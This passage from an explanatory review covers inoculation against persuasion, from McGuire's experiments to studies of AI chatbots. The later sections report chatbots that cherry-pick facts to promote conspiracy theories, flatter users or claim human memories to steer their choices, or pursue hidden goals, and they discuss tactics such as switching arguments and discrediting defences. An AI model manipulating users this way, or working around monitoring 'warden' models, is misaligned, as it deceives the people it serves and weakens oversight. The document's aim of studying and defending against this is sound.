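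In 2004, the psychologists Eric Knowles and Jay Linn proposed a distinction that may help explain why resistance could halve without any visible change in drinking. They treated persuasion as a conflict between forces that draw a person towards an offer and forces that hold the person back. *Alpha strategies* make the offer more attractive, with better arguments, incentives or a more credible source. *Omega strategies* reduce resistance to it, for example by answering a worry, offering a guarantee or distracting the person from objecting.

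Omega strategies work best on people who are ambivalent. If the woman in the housing example likes the idea of lower rents but worries about the school, a promise of school places might win her over, while more figures on rents will do little. If she sees nothing good in the plan, removing every objection would still leave her with no reason to support it. Many people who see a counsellor about their drinking are ambivalent, but many voters on a contested issue are not.

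Adapting to someone's replies can lower their resistance or give them new reasons to agree. When the chatbot answers her point about the school, it removes an objection and perhaps also gives her a new reason in favour. Rolling with resistance is almost purely an omega strategy, since it lowers resistance and leaves the client to supply the reasons. To find out how much each effect contributes to persuasion, researchers have to vary the two separately. Political scientists have made the most progress on this by studying canvassers.

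### What canvassers say on the doorstep

In *deep canvassing*, a campaigner talks with a voter for around ten minutes without judging anything the voter says. Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied 56 canvassers in Miami who were trying to reduce prejudice against transgender people. A canvasser knocked unannounced, asked for the voter's opinion, and showed a video with arguments on both sides. The canvasser then asked about a time when others had judged the voter for being different, and suggested that transgender people have similar experiences. Finally, the canvasser asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind.

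Researchers randomly assigned the 501 people who came to the door to have either this conversation or one about recycling. Online surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit then measured their attitudes. The conversation made people about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a 0–100 "feeling thermometer", compared with the recycling group, and its effects lasted at least three months. Support for a law against discrimination was no higher at first. After six weeks, the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question, and support was then 0.36 points higher than in the recycling group on a scale from −3 to +3.

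They then showed both groups a real attack advertisement against such laws. Support fell in both groups, and the gap between them afterwards was 0.40. So the conversation's effect persisted after the advertisement, although the conversation doesn't seem to have made people less responsive to it.

In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2019), Kalla and Broockman compared a full version of the method with a shorter one. Canvassers in Tennessee and California talked to voters about unauthorized immigrants. In the full version, canvasser and voter exchanged personal stories, including one about a time someone had shown the voter compassion. The shorter version left out the stories but kept the arguments and the corrections of common misconceptions.

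The full version shifted attitudes by *d* = 0.08 relative to a placebo conversation, and the effect lasted at least four months. This is a small effect, about 2 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 27. The estimate includes people who opened the door but declined to talk. Among those who got as far as giving their opinion, the effect was 0.12. The share of inclusive policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. The arguments alone had no detectable effect (*d* = 0.02).

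The full conversations lasted 11 minutes on average and the shorter ones five, so length could explain some of the difference. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations did no better in their second experiment, and that filling the extra time with something else would have introduced another difference. In that experiment, on attitudes to transgender people, stories in a video worked as well (*d* = 0.08) as a version in which canvasser and voter also exchanged their own. A third experiment, by telephone, produced a smaller effect (*d* = 0.04).

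The video result suggests that much of deep canvassing's effect comes from a story that doesn't need to adapt to the voter. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) separated different uses of stories and found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group. The voter's own story of being judged, which canvassers have to draw out with patient questions, may therefore matter less than its place in the script suggests.

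In *Listen for a change*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) tested whether good listening makes people more persuasive. As The Varsity's *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025) reports, 1,485 Americans had ten-minute video conversations about unauthorized immigration with trained canvassers. The researchers separately randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story and whether the canvasser listened especially well. Good listening increased trust and reduced defensiveness, but it did not seem to make canvassers more persuasive. Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Does Listening Really Change Minds* concludes that what people say, particularly in personal stories, may matter more than how they say it.

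As in the drinkers' trial, but with many more people, the persuader's attentiveness lowered resistance and had no clear effect on the outcome. Deep canvassing is therefore weaker evidence for responsive persuasion than it first appears. But "listening" in this experiment meant an attentive, non-judgemental manner, not finding a new argument to fit each objection, which takes knowledge that few canvassers have.

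### How a conversation can wear down a defence

Conversation may weaken defences in two further ways, whatever the persuader's manner. The first is by keeping people busy. In experiments set in shops, Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani (2000) compared people in the role of a customer, who had to attend to an exchange with a salesperson, with people who only observed it. When the salesperson's motive wasn't obvious, the customers suspected it less and rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did. Using persuasion knowledge takes mental effort, and the customers were already using some of theirs on the exchange.

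The difference disappeared when the motive was easy to see, for instance when a compliment came before the purchase instead of after it. A chatbot that hides its purpose should therefore benefit more from a user being busy than one with a campaign's logo at the top. Typed conversation also gives people more time to think than they have with a salesperson in front of them, though a chatbot that replies with six new claims may use up that time.

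The other way depends on how people judge their own resistance. Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty (2002) found that students who resisted a message became more certain of their original view if they believed the message had been strong. In four experiments, Tormala, Clarkson and Petty (2006) showed that people who thought they had resisted badly, for example because their counterarguments seemed weak, became less certain of their view, even though it hadn't changed. They were then easier to persuade with a second message.

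Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can tell a reader that her objection is poor. It can answer her points about the school, parking and the view one after another, until she notices that she has none left. She may still rate her support at 30, so the usual measure would record no persuasion, even though her opinion has become easier to change next time. But if she holds her ground against a chatbot she thinks is formidable, she may become more certain of her view.

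Trying and failing to refute a message may also strengthen a person's new opinion. Derek Rucker and Petty (2004) asked some people to look for faults in a message that was hard to fault. These people were persuaded about as much as those who had simply thought about the message, but they were more certain of their new attitude, apparently because they had tried to reject the message and couldn't. In all these experiments the message was fixed and people assessed their own objections, so the results don't show that a persuader's live rebuttals have the same effect.

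### From trained humans to a responsive chatbot

People in counselling often want to change, at least partly, and they generally know and accept what the counsellor is trying to do. The woman has not asked for help with her views on housing. If the chatbot accepts her objections without arguing and invites her to name the plan's advantages, she may have none to offer. Canvassers are a closer comparison because they turn up uninvited and talk to people who disagree. Their lasting effects are small.

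A chatbot also has no personal experiences to share. Canvassers told stories about immigrants they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants. A chatbot has to borrow a story or make one up, although the video experiment suggests that a borrowed one can work. Non-judgemental listening may also persuade less when a machine does it, if people don't much care what the machine thinks of them. But a chatbot can draw on far more facts than a volunteer with a short list of talking points, so the failure of the canvassers' arguments is weak evidence of how a chatbot's would do.

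None of these experiments gave people a defence beforehand, so we can't use them to estimate a protection rate. They do suggest that a chatbot that stops pushing when someone disagrees will face fewer objections, but that backing off alone will change few minds, except perhaps among people who are ambivalent or highly reactant. The information in the chatbot's replies therefore probably accounts for most of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversation over a short text. A user who has stopped objecting may not have been persuaded, so to find out whether a defence has failed, researchers need to measure the user's opinion and how certain they are of it, then measure both again a month later.

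## How inoculation builds resistance

Inoculation takes place before the persuasion attempt. In the housing example, the neighbour explained where the rent argument fails a month before the woman opened the campaign's chatbot. How much this helps her depends on whether it only gave her an answer to that argument or made her harder to persuade about housing in general. Psychologists have been trying to tell these two effects apart since the early 1960s.

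### The first experiments

William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis wanted to study beliefs that people held firmly but had never had to defend. They expected these beliefs to be fragile, just as someone raised in a germ-free room may look healthy but fall ill on first contact with a virus. They called such beliefs *cultural truisms* and found them in everyday health advice, such as brushing your teeth after every meal. At least three-quarters of the students they tested marked the top of a 15-point scale of agreement.

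In their 1961 experiment, students first prepared to defend some of the truisms. For a *supportive* defence, they worked on arguments for the truism. For a *refutational* defence, they worked on arguments against it and answers to those arguments. Two days later, they read essays attacking the truisms and then rated how much they agreed with each truism. For comparison, the researchers left some truisms undefended and others unattacked. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978) reviews the scores, and the protection rates below follow from them.

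| Treatment of the belief | Agreement (15-point scale) | Protection rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 12.62 | – |
| Attack only | 6.64 | – |
| Supportive defence, then attack | 7.39 | 13% |
| Refutational defence, then attack | just over 10 | about 60% |

The attack nearly halved agreement with undefended beliefs, and the supportive defence hardly helped. Before the attack, the supportive defence had seemed better because it raised agreement to 14.34. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect. A campaign that only tells its supporters why they are right may do well in the next poll and then lose them to the first good counterargument.

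The attack was a printed essay, so it couldn't respond to anything a student thought or wrote. McGuire usually presented these experiments as a test of analytical thinking, in which students underlined the main clause of each paragraph. Few of them are likely to have suspected that anyone was trying to change their minds, whereas someone who opens a campaign's chatbot has good reason to suspect this.

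In *Sixty Years Later* (2023), Fransen, Mollen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 679 students at three Dutch universities. They used two truisms, one about the benefits of antibiotics and one about investing in education. The attack was again a fixed essay, which students read two to seven days after the preparation. Agreement fell by 2.22 points without preparation, 2.40 after a supportive essay and 1.40 after inoculation. Inoculation therefore prevented 37% of the drop seen without preparation, well below the 60% in the original experiment.

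The 37% protection rate may be too high. Just after the preparation, inoculated students agreed slightly less with the truisms than unprepared students did (12.91 against 13.13). This gap could be chance, but reading an essay that airs objections to a belief may well reduce agreement with it. If we measure the inoculated group's fall from the unprepared group's starting point, the protection rate is 27%. The benefit was also clearer for education (43%) than for antibiotics (24%), where chance could explain the difference from no preparation.

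The replication also found a problem with the germ-free analogy. In a pilot test, none of McGuire's original truisms reached an average of 13 on the 15-point scale, and one scored 6.25. Beliefs that nobody questions seem to have become rarer, and people's views on housing have always been open to question.

### Threat, refutation and arguments nobody prepared for

An inoculation treatment works through two components. The first is *threat*, the realization that one's belief is open to attack. (In reactance theory, the word refers to a threat to someone's freedom.) A designer can create threat with an explicit warning or, as McGuire did, just by mentioning a counterargument. The second is *refutational preemption*, raising counterarguments and answering them in advance.

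In McGuire's account, threat motivates people to defend a belief, and refutation gives them arguments and some practice in defending it. A supportive essay also provides arguments, but people skim it because they see no reason to collect arguments for something they have never doubted.

This account predicts that inoculation protects people even from arguments the treatment never mentioned, because a motivated person will look for further support. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) tested this on 168 students in a single two-hour session. A refutational essay might answer two objections to yearly medical checkups, that they would swamp doctors and get in the way of specialist medicine. The students read, but couldn't reply to, a 600-word attack that either developed those two objections or raised two new ones, for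 example that checkups turn people into hypochondriacs.

Agreement without any attack averaged 12.44. These are the scores when the defence came before the attack:

| Defence | Attack used the refuted arguments | Attack used new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutation alone stopped 89% of the damage from arguments it had covered and 1% of the damage from new ones. When students had also read a supportive essay, the figure for new arguments was 52%. McGuire concluded that refutation had made students want support for their belief and that the essay had supplied it. Students who got only the refutation had no time to find support, because the attack came within minutes. If he was right, their protection against new arguments should grow over the following days, then shrink as the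 motivation to find support wears off.

The other early experiments fit the first half of that prediction. Vinson reports that in one with no delay before the attack, refuting the arguments used in the attack reduced its effect by 60%, and refuting different arguments reduced it by 30%. In another, the attack came a week later and lowered undefended beliefs from 13.23 to 5.73. Students who had read refutations of different arguments still scored 8.70, which means the refutations prevented 40% of the drop. Students who had read refutations of the same arguments did not do reliably better.

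The week-long experiment also gave some clues about how the protection worked. Prepared students found the attack less credible, whether or not it used the arguments they had seen refuted. But when McGuire asked students to write down arguments against the attack, the prepared students wrote only slightly more than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore provided fair evidence that inoculation makes people discount the other side's case in general, but very little evidence that it leads them to develop arguments of their own.

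This distinction matters once the chatbot moves from rents to schools, because the woman then has only whatever general protection the lesson gave her. McGuire warned against applying the results to attacks by friends or by an authority figure in the room. He also expected a supportive defence to help more with contested beliefs than with truisms, because people who know that others disagree with them already have a reason to pay attention to supporting arguments.

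### Reading a rebuttal or writing one

McGuire and Papageorgis had some students read refutations (*passive* refutation) and others write their own (*active* refutation). A student in the active condition might get a one-sentence argument against toothbrushing and a blank space to answer it in. Writing should give people more practice, but it only works if they can think of something to write.

Foster (1968) reports in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength* that about half the students who wrote without an outline produced at most one defensive argument. Those who had an outline mostly reworded it. Fransen and colleagues judged from the original averages that reading and writing had worked equally well, and used only reading in their replication.

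Active exercises also carry a risk. In a pilot study, Foster asked students to write, but not refute, arguments against widely held beliefs, and the students' opinions moved towards the arguments they had written. People who spell out the other side's case and can't answer it may partly persuade themselves.

A partner who helps when people run out of ideas might solve this problem. Quereshi and Strauss (1980) tried something similar in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, where people had to defend a contested belief against attack in a discussion. Their results supported the idea that having to defend a belief makes people more resistant. A chatbot can now serve as each person's own discussion partner.

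### What the pooled experiments show

In 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation in a meta-analysis. Inoculated people resisted attacks better than people with no preparation (*d* of about 0.43) and better than people who had read supportive messages (*d* of about 0.22). Dutch students' ratings after the attack had a standard deviation of about 2 points on the 15-point scale, or 15 points out of 100. With that spread, the advantage over unprepared people is about 6 points out of 100.

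Three of their other results bear on McGuire's theory:

- Refuting different arguments from those in the attack protected people as well as refuting the same ones.
- Treatments that produced more threat did not produce significantly more resistance.
- Protection was about the same immediately and after a moderate delay, and it declined after about two weeks. It did not rise first, as McGuire had predicted.

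The first result is the most encouraging for anyone facing a chatbot, and it seems to contradict the 1% protection rate in McGuire's table. But the meta-analysis left out all of McGuire's experiments because the original reports lacked the necessary statistics, as Fransen and colleagues explain. Many later researchers also used contested topics instead of truisms. People who already know some arguments on an issue may need less time to find support for their view, so an unfamiliar attack would sway them less even if McGuire was right about truisms.

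In these experiments, researchers usually picked the "different" argument beforehand and put it into a fixed message. They did not look for the argument that each person would find hardest to answer, so inoculation could protect people well against new arguments on average but poorly against the worst one for each person.

The result on threat is harder to interpret. People can infer from almost any refutation that somebody disagrees with them, so even the weakest treatments may have created enough threat to motivate them. If so, adding more threat would make no difference, although removing it entirely might. Researchers can study threat without refutation by using forewarnings, which they have since tried against chatbots.

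### Teaching the tricks instead of the answers

Refuting every false claim separately takes a lot of work, so some researchers teach people to recognize manipulative techniques instead. In the online game *Bad News*, players run a fake news operation and learn to impersonate experts, stir up emotions and spread conspiracy theories. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden reported in 2019 that about 15,000 players rated short manipulative posts as less reliable after playing than before. The study had no control group, and the "attack" was a set of fixed posts that players only had to judge.

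In 2022, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested short animated videos that each explained one technique, such as scapegoating or presenting a false choice between two options. They also ran some of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within about a day, YouTube asked a sample of viewers, and a control group who hadn't seen the advertisement, which technique a short headline used. Among the 22,632 people who answered, those who had seen a video chose correctly about 5 percentage points more often. The gain was small, but advertisements can reach millions of people cheaply. Again, the headline was fixed text that couldn't respond to the viewer, and the study didn't measure whether the headline changed opinions.

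Unlike McGuire's treatments, these lessons are not meant to strengthen any particular belief. Fransen and colleagues point out that people can know a message is misleading and still be influenced by it.

Critics worry, as Orchinik and Rand do about warnings, that these lessons make people more sceptical of true and false claims alike instead of better at telling them apart. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier experiments on games such as *Bad News* with a method that separates these two effects. They concluded that the games mainly made players more inclined to call any headline false.

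Some researchers who favour inoculation have responded to critics by changing the treatment, and others by pooling more evidence. Leder and colleagues (2024) found that players became more discerning when the games included practice with feedback. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 meta-analysis by van der Linden, Simchon and Lewandowsky, which shows that inoculation improves people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable information. Van der Linden helped to create *Bad News*, so a similar result from a team with no stake in the method would be more convincing. Both sides may be partly right, since the critics examined games and the meta-analysis covers inoculation more broadly.

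This dispute may matter less for a user of the housing chatbot than it seems to. A chatbot that politely lists figures on rents and car ownership uses none of the tricks in the videos. If the woman has only learned to spot scapegoating, she won't find any in the chatbot's messages. If she has become suspicious of everything, she may resist the chatbot even when its figures are right.

### Why protection fades

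Protection might fade because people stop feeling that their belief is under threat, or because they forget what they learned. In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported five experiments, with 11,759 participants in total, that followed people over time after text, video or game treatments. Texts and videos could still protect people a month later, while the effects of games faded faster. The tests used misleading material that the researchers had prepared in advance and that couldn't respond to participants.

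The researchers also gave some people a *booster*, a short follow-up treatment. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the original lesson strengthened their resistance, but boosters that renewed the sense of threat did much less. This is consistent with the weak results for threat in the 2010 meta-analysis. The practical rule for designers is to make the lesson memorable and repeat it, rather than renew the sense of threat.

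Memory matters for resistance, but remembering an answer about rents doesn't help people answer a new argument about schools. They may remember something more general, such as that the campaign's case sounded good until someone looked into it. That would fit the early finding that prepared students found even unfamiliar attacks less credible. A month after the neighbour's visit, the woman may have forgotten the figures and kept only this impression. It might make her wary of the chatbot's first few claims, but it won't help her answer them.

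### Inoculation by chatbot

A chatbot can give people the help that McGuire's students lacked when they faced a blank sheet. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one called Forty, which runs on GPT-4o. Forty first argues against a true claim, for example about dental hygiene, and then guides the user through disproving four misconceptions. The researchers recruited 65 people online and analysed 61, excluding four who failed an attention check.

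Each participant took four lessons on different topics. In one they talked to Forty, in one they read a supportive essay, in one they wrote refutations of the four misconceptions, and in one they had no preparation. The attack followed immediately. It was a five-paragraph essay that supported the same misconceptions with misused citations, and participants couldn't reply to it.

The table shows how many points certainty about the true claim fell after the attack, on a 15-point scale. The second column of figures comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and between topics.

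| Preparation | Average fall | Fall estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 1.72 |
| Reading | 1.80 | 1.27 |
| Writing | 1.62 | 1.68 |
| Chatbot | 0.50 | 1.40 |

On simple averages, the chatbot's protection rate was 77%, a statistically significant advantage over no preparation. But these averages don't account for certainty falling much more on some topics than on others. In the statistical model that does, the rate was 19%, and none of the three treatments differed reliably from no preparation.

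The averages are also less reliable because the researchers removed outlying scores before comparing them, and an outlier may be someone the attack persuaded completely. Certainty rose by 0.24 points during the chatbot lesson and fell by 0.50 after the attack, which should leave it 0.26 lower overall, but the reported fall is 1.35. Removing different people's scores from each comparison would explain the mismatch. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer Forty to a page of text, although it doesn't rule out an advantage.

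Linegar and colleagues ran a far larger test around the 2024 US presidential election. They surveyed 5,432 registered voters shortly before election day and 4,385 of them again the week after. The treatment group got answers to rumours about either non-citizens voting or errors in the voter rolls, such as dead people who were still registered. GPT-4o wrote this material, and voters either read it as an article or went through it with a chatbot that followed a script but could answer questions. The control group got material on unrelated topics, such as making a plan to vote.

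For the attack, everyone then read two short published articles that made the false claims. The articles were fixed, and the researchers did not tell people that the claims were true. On a scale from 0 to 10, agreement with the rumours rose by 0.19 points in the control group and fell by 0.13 in the treatment group. This gap of 0.32 points shrank to 0.20 after the election.

The protection rate is 168%, mostly because the articles persuaded hardly anybody. Average agreement with the rumours was 4.7 before the experiment, so many voters already half believed them, and part of the treatment's effect must have come from correcting existing beliefs rather than protecting people from new ones.

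The treatment also lowered agreement with other rumours on the same topic that it hadn't covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 after the election. This looks like the broad protection McGuire hoped for, but participants read no article promoting those rumours during the experiment, so the result doesn't show that they could have resisted a new attack. Confidence in the national election rose by 0.16 points at the same time, so the treatment doesn't seem to have caused blanket distrust. That gain had faded by the second survey, when supporters of the winning side had become much more confident anyway.

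The article and the chatbot reduced belief in the rumours by similar amounts, though the article group had only 624 people, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. If a static page works about as well as a conversation, election officials could distribute it cheaply. But anyone running a persuasive chatbot could also copy that page into its instructions, which would then include the answers its listeners had prepared.

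## Inoculation when the persuader can change arguments

If the woman rebuts the housing chatbot's argument about rents, the chatbot can move on to school places, then to local shops. Whether she only has answers to particular arguments or is harder to persuade in general therefore matters much more against a chatbot than against a leaflet.

### Twenty arguments and five answers

Suppose there are 20 equally good arguments for the plan, and the woman has answers to five of them. A leaflet uses four of the 20, picked at random. On average, one of its four arguments is one she can answer (4 × 5/20). The chance that it avoids all five is the number of ways to pick four arguments from the 15 she can't answer, divided by the number of ways to pick four from all 20:

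1,365 ÷ 4,845 ≈ 28%

The chatbot tries one argument at a time, drops any that she rebuts, and carries on until it has made four that she can't answer. On average this takes

4 × (20 + 1) ÷ (15 + 1) = 5.25 tries

Her preparation therefore adds only 1.25 messages to the number the chatbot needs. If she has answers to 15 of the 20 arguments, the same formula gives 4 × 21 ÷ 6 = 14 messages, and she may well close the window before then. A chatbot that knew which arguments to avoid would need only four messages in either case.

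A different lesson, by comparison, gives her no answers to particular arguments but weakens every argument by a quarter. In this example, an argument normally moves her 2 points, and one she can answer doesn't move her at all.

| Defence | Shift from the leaflet | Shift from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| Answers to 5 of 20 arguments | 6 | 8 |
| Every argument weakened by a quarter | 6 | 6 |

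Each defence reduces the leaflet's effect on her by 25%. The answers to particular arguments don't protect her against the chatbot. The general protection still reduces the chatbot's effect by 25%, because it weakens all the arguments equally and the chatbot gains nothing by switching between them.

The chatbot's advantage here depends on having extra turns. With only four messages, it would do no better than the leaflet. Extra turns would also help it against general protection, since it could make up for weaker arguments by using more of them. At 1.5 points each, it would need between five and six arguments to get back to 8 points. Chatbots can produce many claims, so even general protection may only slow them down.

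Two of the assumptions favour the chatbot. One is that she tells it when an argument has failed. If she keeps her rebuttal to herself, it gets no signal to drop the argument. The other is that all the arguments are equally good. Suppose instead that the best five would move her 3 points each and the other 15 only 1 point each. Four of the best would shift an unprepared person by 12 points. If the lesson covered the best five, the chatbot would have to use weaker ones and would gain only 4 points, a protection rate of 67% even though it could switch freely. Lessons should therefore cover the strongest arguments, which may not be the easiest to refute.

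### The evidence on unfamiliar arguments

How well inoculation works against a persuader that can change arguments depends on whether it protects people against arguments it never covered. Banas and Rains's meta-analysis suggests that it does, although McGuire found almost no such protection when the attack came within minutes of a refutation.

*Can Inoculation Withstand Multiple Attacks?* (Ivanov, Pfau and Parker, 2009) came closer to testing a persuader that keeps going. It studied 433 American business students who thought well of cars or televisions made in Japan or the United States. Some students read an inoculation message that refuted criticisms of the products. Others read a supportive message or nothing. Two weeks later, everyone saw an advertisement attacking the products. A fourth group then got a *restoration* message, which tried to repair the damage. After another two weeks,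 everyone saw a second attack, either the same advertisement or a different one.

The students' average opinion was initially 5.74 on a 7-point scale. The protection rates below are approximate because they are based on each group's fall from that average.

| Treatment | Students | Opinion after both attacks | Protection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 3.38 | – |
| Supportive message | 58 | 4.81 | 61% |
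| Restoration after the first attack | 65 | 4.81 | 61% |
| Inoculation | 173 | 5.37 | 84% |

Inoculation held up well. In a separate comparison of inoculated students across the two attacks, their average opinion fell from 5.73 after the first to 5.46 after the second. After the second attack, they also recognized fewer arguments for their side as ones they had thought of. The second attack may have worn them down, or the inoculation may have faded over the extra two weeks. The researchers couldn't tell which, because every student saw both attacks.

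The inoculated students did about as well whether the second attack was new or repeated. This is limited evidence that inoculation protects against a persuader that changes arguments. The second advertisement differed from the first, but not necessarily from what the inoculation had covered, and Ivanov and colleagues describe such attacks as variations on a theme. They also planned their sample to detect an effect of *r* = .20, or about half a point on their scale. The total decline between the two attacks was 0.27 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size.

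*Examining the Blanket of Protection Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) tested whether inoculating people on one topic would protect their views on others. Researchers attacked the participants' views on three topics that the treatment hadn't covered. On two of them, inoculated people felt more threat, produced more counterarguments and changed their attitudes less than a control group did. This makes it more plausible that inoculating people on rents can also help them resist arguments about schools.

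The protection seems to have come mainly from counterarguing. People who think of objections on the spot can counter a new argument in a leaflet, but a chatbot can answer their objections. The general discounting that McGuire saw in his week-long experiment should hold up better in conversation, because it gives a chatbot no particular objection to answer.

These experiments are reasonable evidence that inoculation protects people somewhat against unfamiliar arguments in a fixed message. To test how well it protects them against a persuader that picks its arguments to suit each person, researchers could inoculate people against a few arguments and then randomly assign them to one of three chatbots. One would use only those arguments, another would avoid them, and the third would use whichever arguments seemed to be working.

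### Warning people against the warning

A persuader can also attack the inoculation itself. In 2013, John Banas and Gregory Miller tested this with *Loose Change: Final Cut*, a film that promotes conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001. They inoculated people against the film, either with facts that contradicted it or by explaining flaws in its logic. Both treatments increased resistance, and the factual one increased it more. Inoculation protected people less when they first received a *metainoculation* message, which warned them about the inoculation they were about to get. The review *Inoculation theory* includes inoculation in its list of things that researchers have inoculated people against.

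The housing campaign could do the same by sending a leaflet before the neighbour's visit, warning that opponents of the plan will claim to have disproved the rent argument and explaining why nobody should believe them. The campaign wouldn't need to know which five answers the woman would learn. If the visit would otherwise have left her with a general doubt about the campaign, the leaflet could weaken her defence against all 20 arguments.

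Timing limits this tactic. In Banas and Miller's experiment, the metainoculation came before the inoculation, but a campaign chatbot will often talk to people who have already been inoculated. It would then have to discredit something they already believe, which may be harder, and raising the subject could remind them of their counterarguments. An assistant that someone talks to every day has a better chance of reaching them before the inoculation does.

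### Looking for tricks in a stream of facts

Technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognize manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating, on any topic, so it seems well suited to a persuader that changes arguments but keeps using those techniques. However, the persuader can drop the techniques as easily as it can drop an argument, and rely on plain factual claims instead. If those claims include invented figures, people can't distinguish them from true ones without checking.

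*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested a persuader of this kind. GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 818 Americans, under instructions to make only accurate claims. It could still mislead them by choosing which facts to mention. Inoculation can teach people about cherry-picking, but they can't catch it without knowing what the chatbot left out. The limit to accurate claims should hamper a persuader most when its position is false, and less in something like a housing campaign, where it has many accurate claims to choose from.

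Learning to recognize a technique may not improve people's judgement of facts. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation helped people identify emotional manipulation. It made them better at telling true information from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

Their own experiment comes closest so far to testing inoculated people against an opponent that can reply. They had 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. In ten of its 28 turns, the chatbot used one of five manipulative tactics, such as flattering the user or claiming to have human memories. Before chatting, one group of 30 people read a briefing on the five tactics. Another 30 read it and also wrote an example of a manipulative message, much as players of *Bad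 News* do.

| Preparation | Share of steered choices that went the chatbot's way | Share of manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing | 59.3% | 10.7% |

The briefings seem to have helped, but chance could explain the difference (*p* = .073 for each, corrected for multiple comparisons). An experiment with 30 people per group would quite often miss a real effect of this size. A protection rate also can't be calculated from these figures, because some people would have accepted the suggestions without the manipulation, and no group received them that way.

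This was an easy test for the defence in one respect, because people had learned about exactly the tactics they were going to meet, and the chatbot used each one at a fixed turn. It adapted its wording to the conversation but did not change its strategy when people noticed a tactic or resisted. Even so, people who had read the briefing flagged only about one in ten manipulative messages. Across all groups, people followed the chatbot's suggestion 77% of the time when it came with flattery, and flagged the flattery only 4% of the time. The briefed groups would have had even less to notice if the chatbot had learned to avoid the five tactics.

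Lessons about the source might be harder for a persuader to evade than lessons about its techniques. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes teaching people about AI by letting them experience its failures, such as confident errors and excessive agreement with the user. Someone a chatbot has fooled once may be more careful with its claims on any subject. Komissarov supports the idea with informal observations of students and describes it as empirically untested. Orchinik and Rand also warned people about the source before they had at least three exchanges with a chatbot, but the warnings gave them no practice in refuting arguments.

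### Defences that people build for themselves

The strongest case for inoculation is that people who are taught five answers can add to them. In McGuire's theory, threat motivates people to find answers that nobody taught them. They can also get answers from others. Ivanov, Sims and colleagues studied how inoculated people talk to others, both for reassurance and to argue for their view. If the woman mentions the school to her neighbour, she may learn a sixth answer.

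A treatment can also strengthen the motivation to resist. *Boosting the Potency of Resistance* (2013) combined inoculation with reactance by leading people to expect that the coming message would threaten their freedom. Compared with people given ordinary inoculation, these people felt more threat and more anger at the source of the attack, counterargued more, and changed their attitudes less. Anger at a source offers general protection, since changing the argument doesn't remove it. But it could also make people reject sound advice, and a chatbot that turns out to be courteous may defuse it.

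Other results count against relying on threat. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) tested messages meant to protect people's commitment to their New Year resolutions. The messages produced the usual sense of threat but no resistance in attitudes, confidence or intentions. *The Role of Threat and Counterarguing in Therapeutic Inoculation* (2022) reports that the treatment raised threat and counterarguing only among people who already favoured the position it defended. The woman already opposes the housing plan, so a lesson against it might prompt her to look for further answers, but an undecided neighbour may not look for any.

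Building defences also takes time, and once the conversation starts, the woman has only until her next reply.

### When the defender adapts too

People who design defences can also use chatbots. Szabó and colleagues built one that adapts its lesson to each person, but the lesson ends before the attack begins, so it can't respond to the arguments that follow. A defence that stays active during the conversation doesn't have to predict the persuader's arguments.

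Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a defence in the form of a cartoon dog that barked when a second AI model detected manipulation. The dog also showed a short, dismissible question about the message. When the chatbot tried to steer a choice, people who had the dog but no briefing picked the option it promoted 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people with no defence. No other defence in the experiment had a statistically reliable effect. In one choice, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the people with no defence picked it, compared with 13% of those with the dog.

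*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second model could protect users from a manipulative chatbot. The 120 participants discussed decisions, such as which fund to invest in, with a chatbot that sometimes had a hidden goal. In half the conditions, the second model read the conversation and could send the user private advice after each message. When the chatbot had a hidden goal, it succeeded 65.4% of the time without this adviser and 30.4% with it, even though the adviser was the weaker model. The advice also made people somewhat warier of honest chatbots, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. The manipulative chatbot couldn't see the advice and could detect it only through the user's replies, so the experiment doesn't show how well the adviser would work against a persuader that knew about it.

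Neither helper is inoculation, because people learn nothing in advance and lose the protection when they switch the helper off. But defenders could use similar monitoring to improve the lessons, recording which arguments a campaign's chatbot uses and adding answers to the ones that work. In the example, going from five answers to 15 would raise the number of messages the chatbot wastes from 1.25 to 10, if people could remember all 15.

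## How AI persuaders adapt and how much it adds

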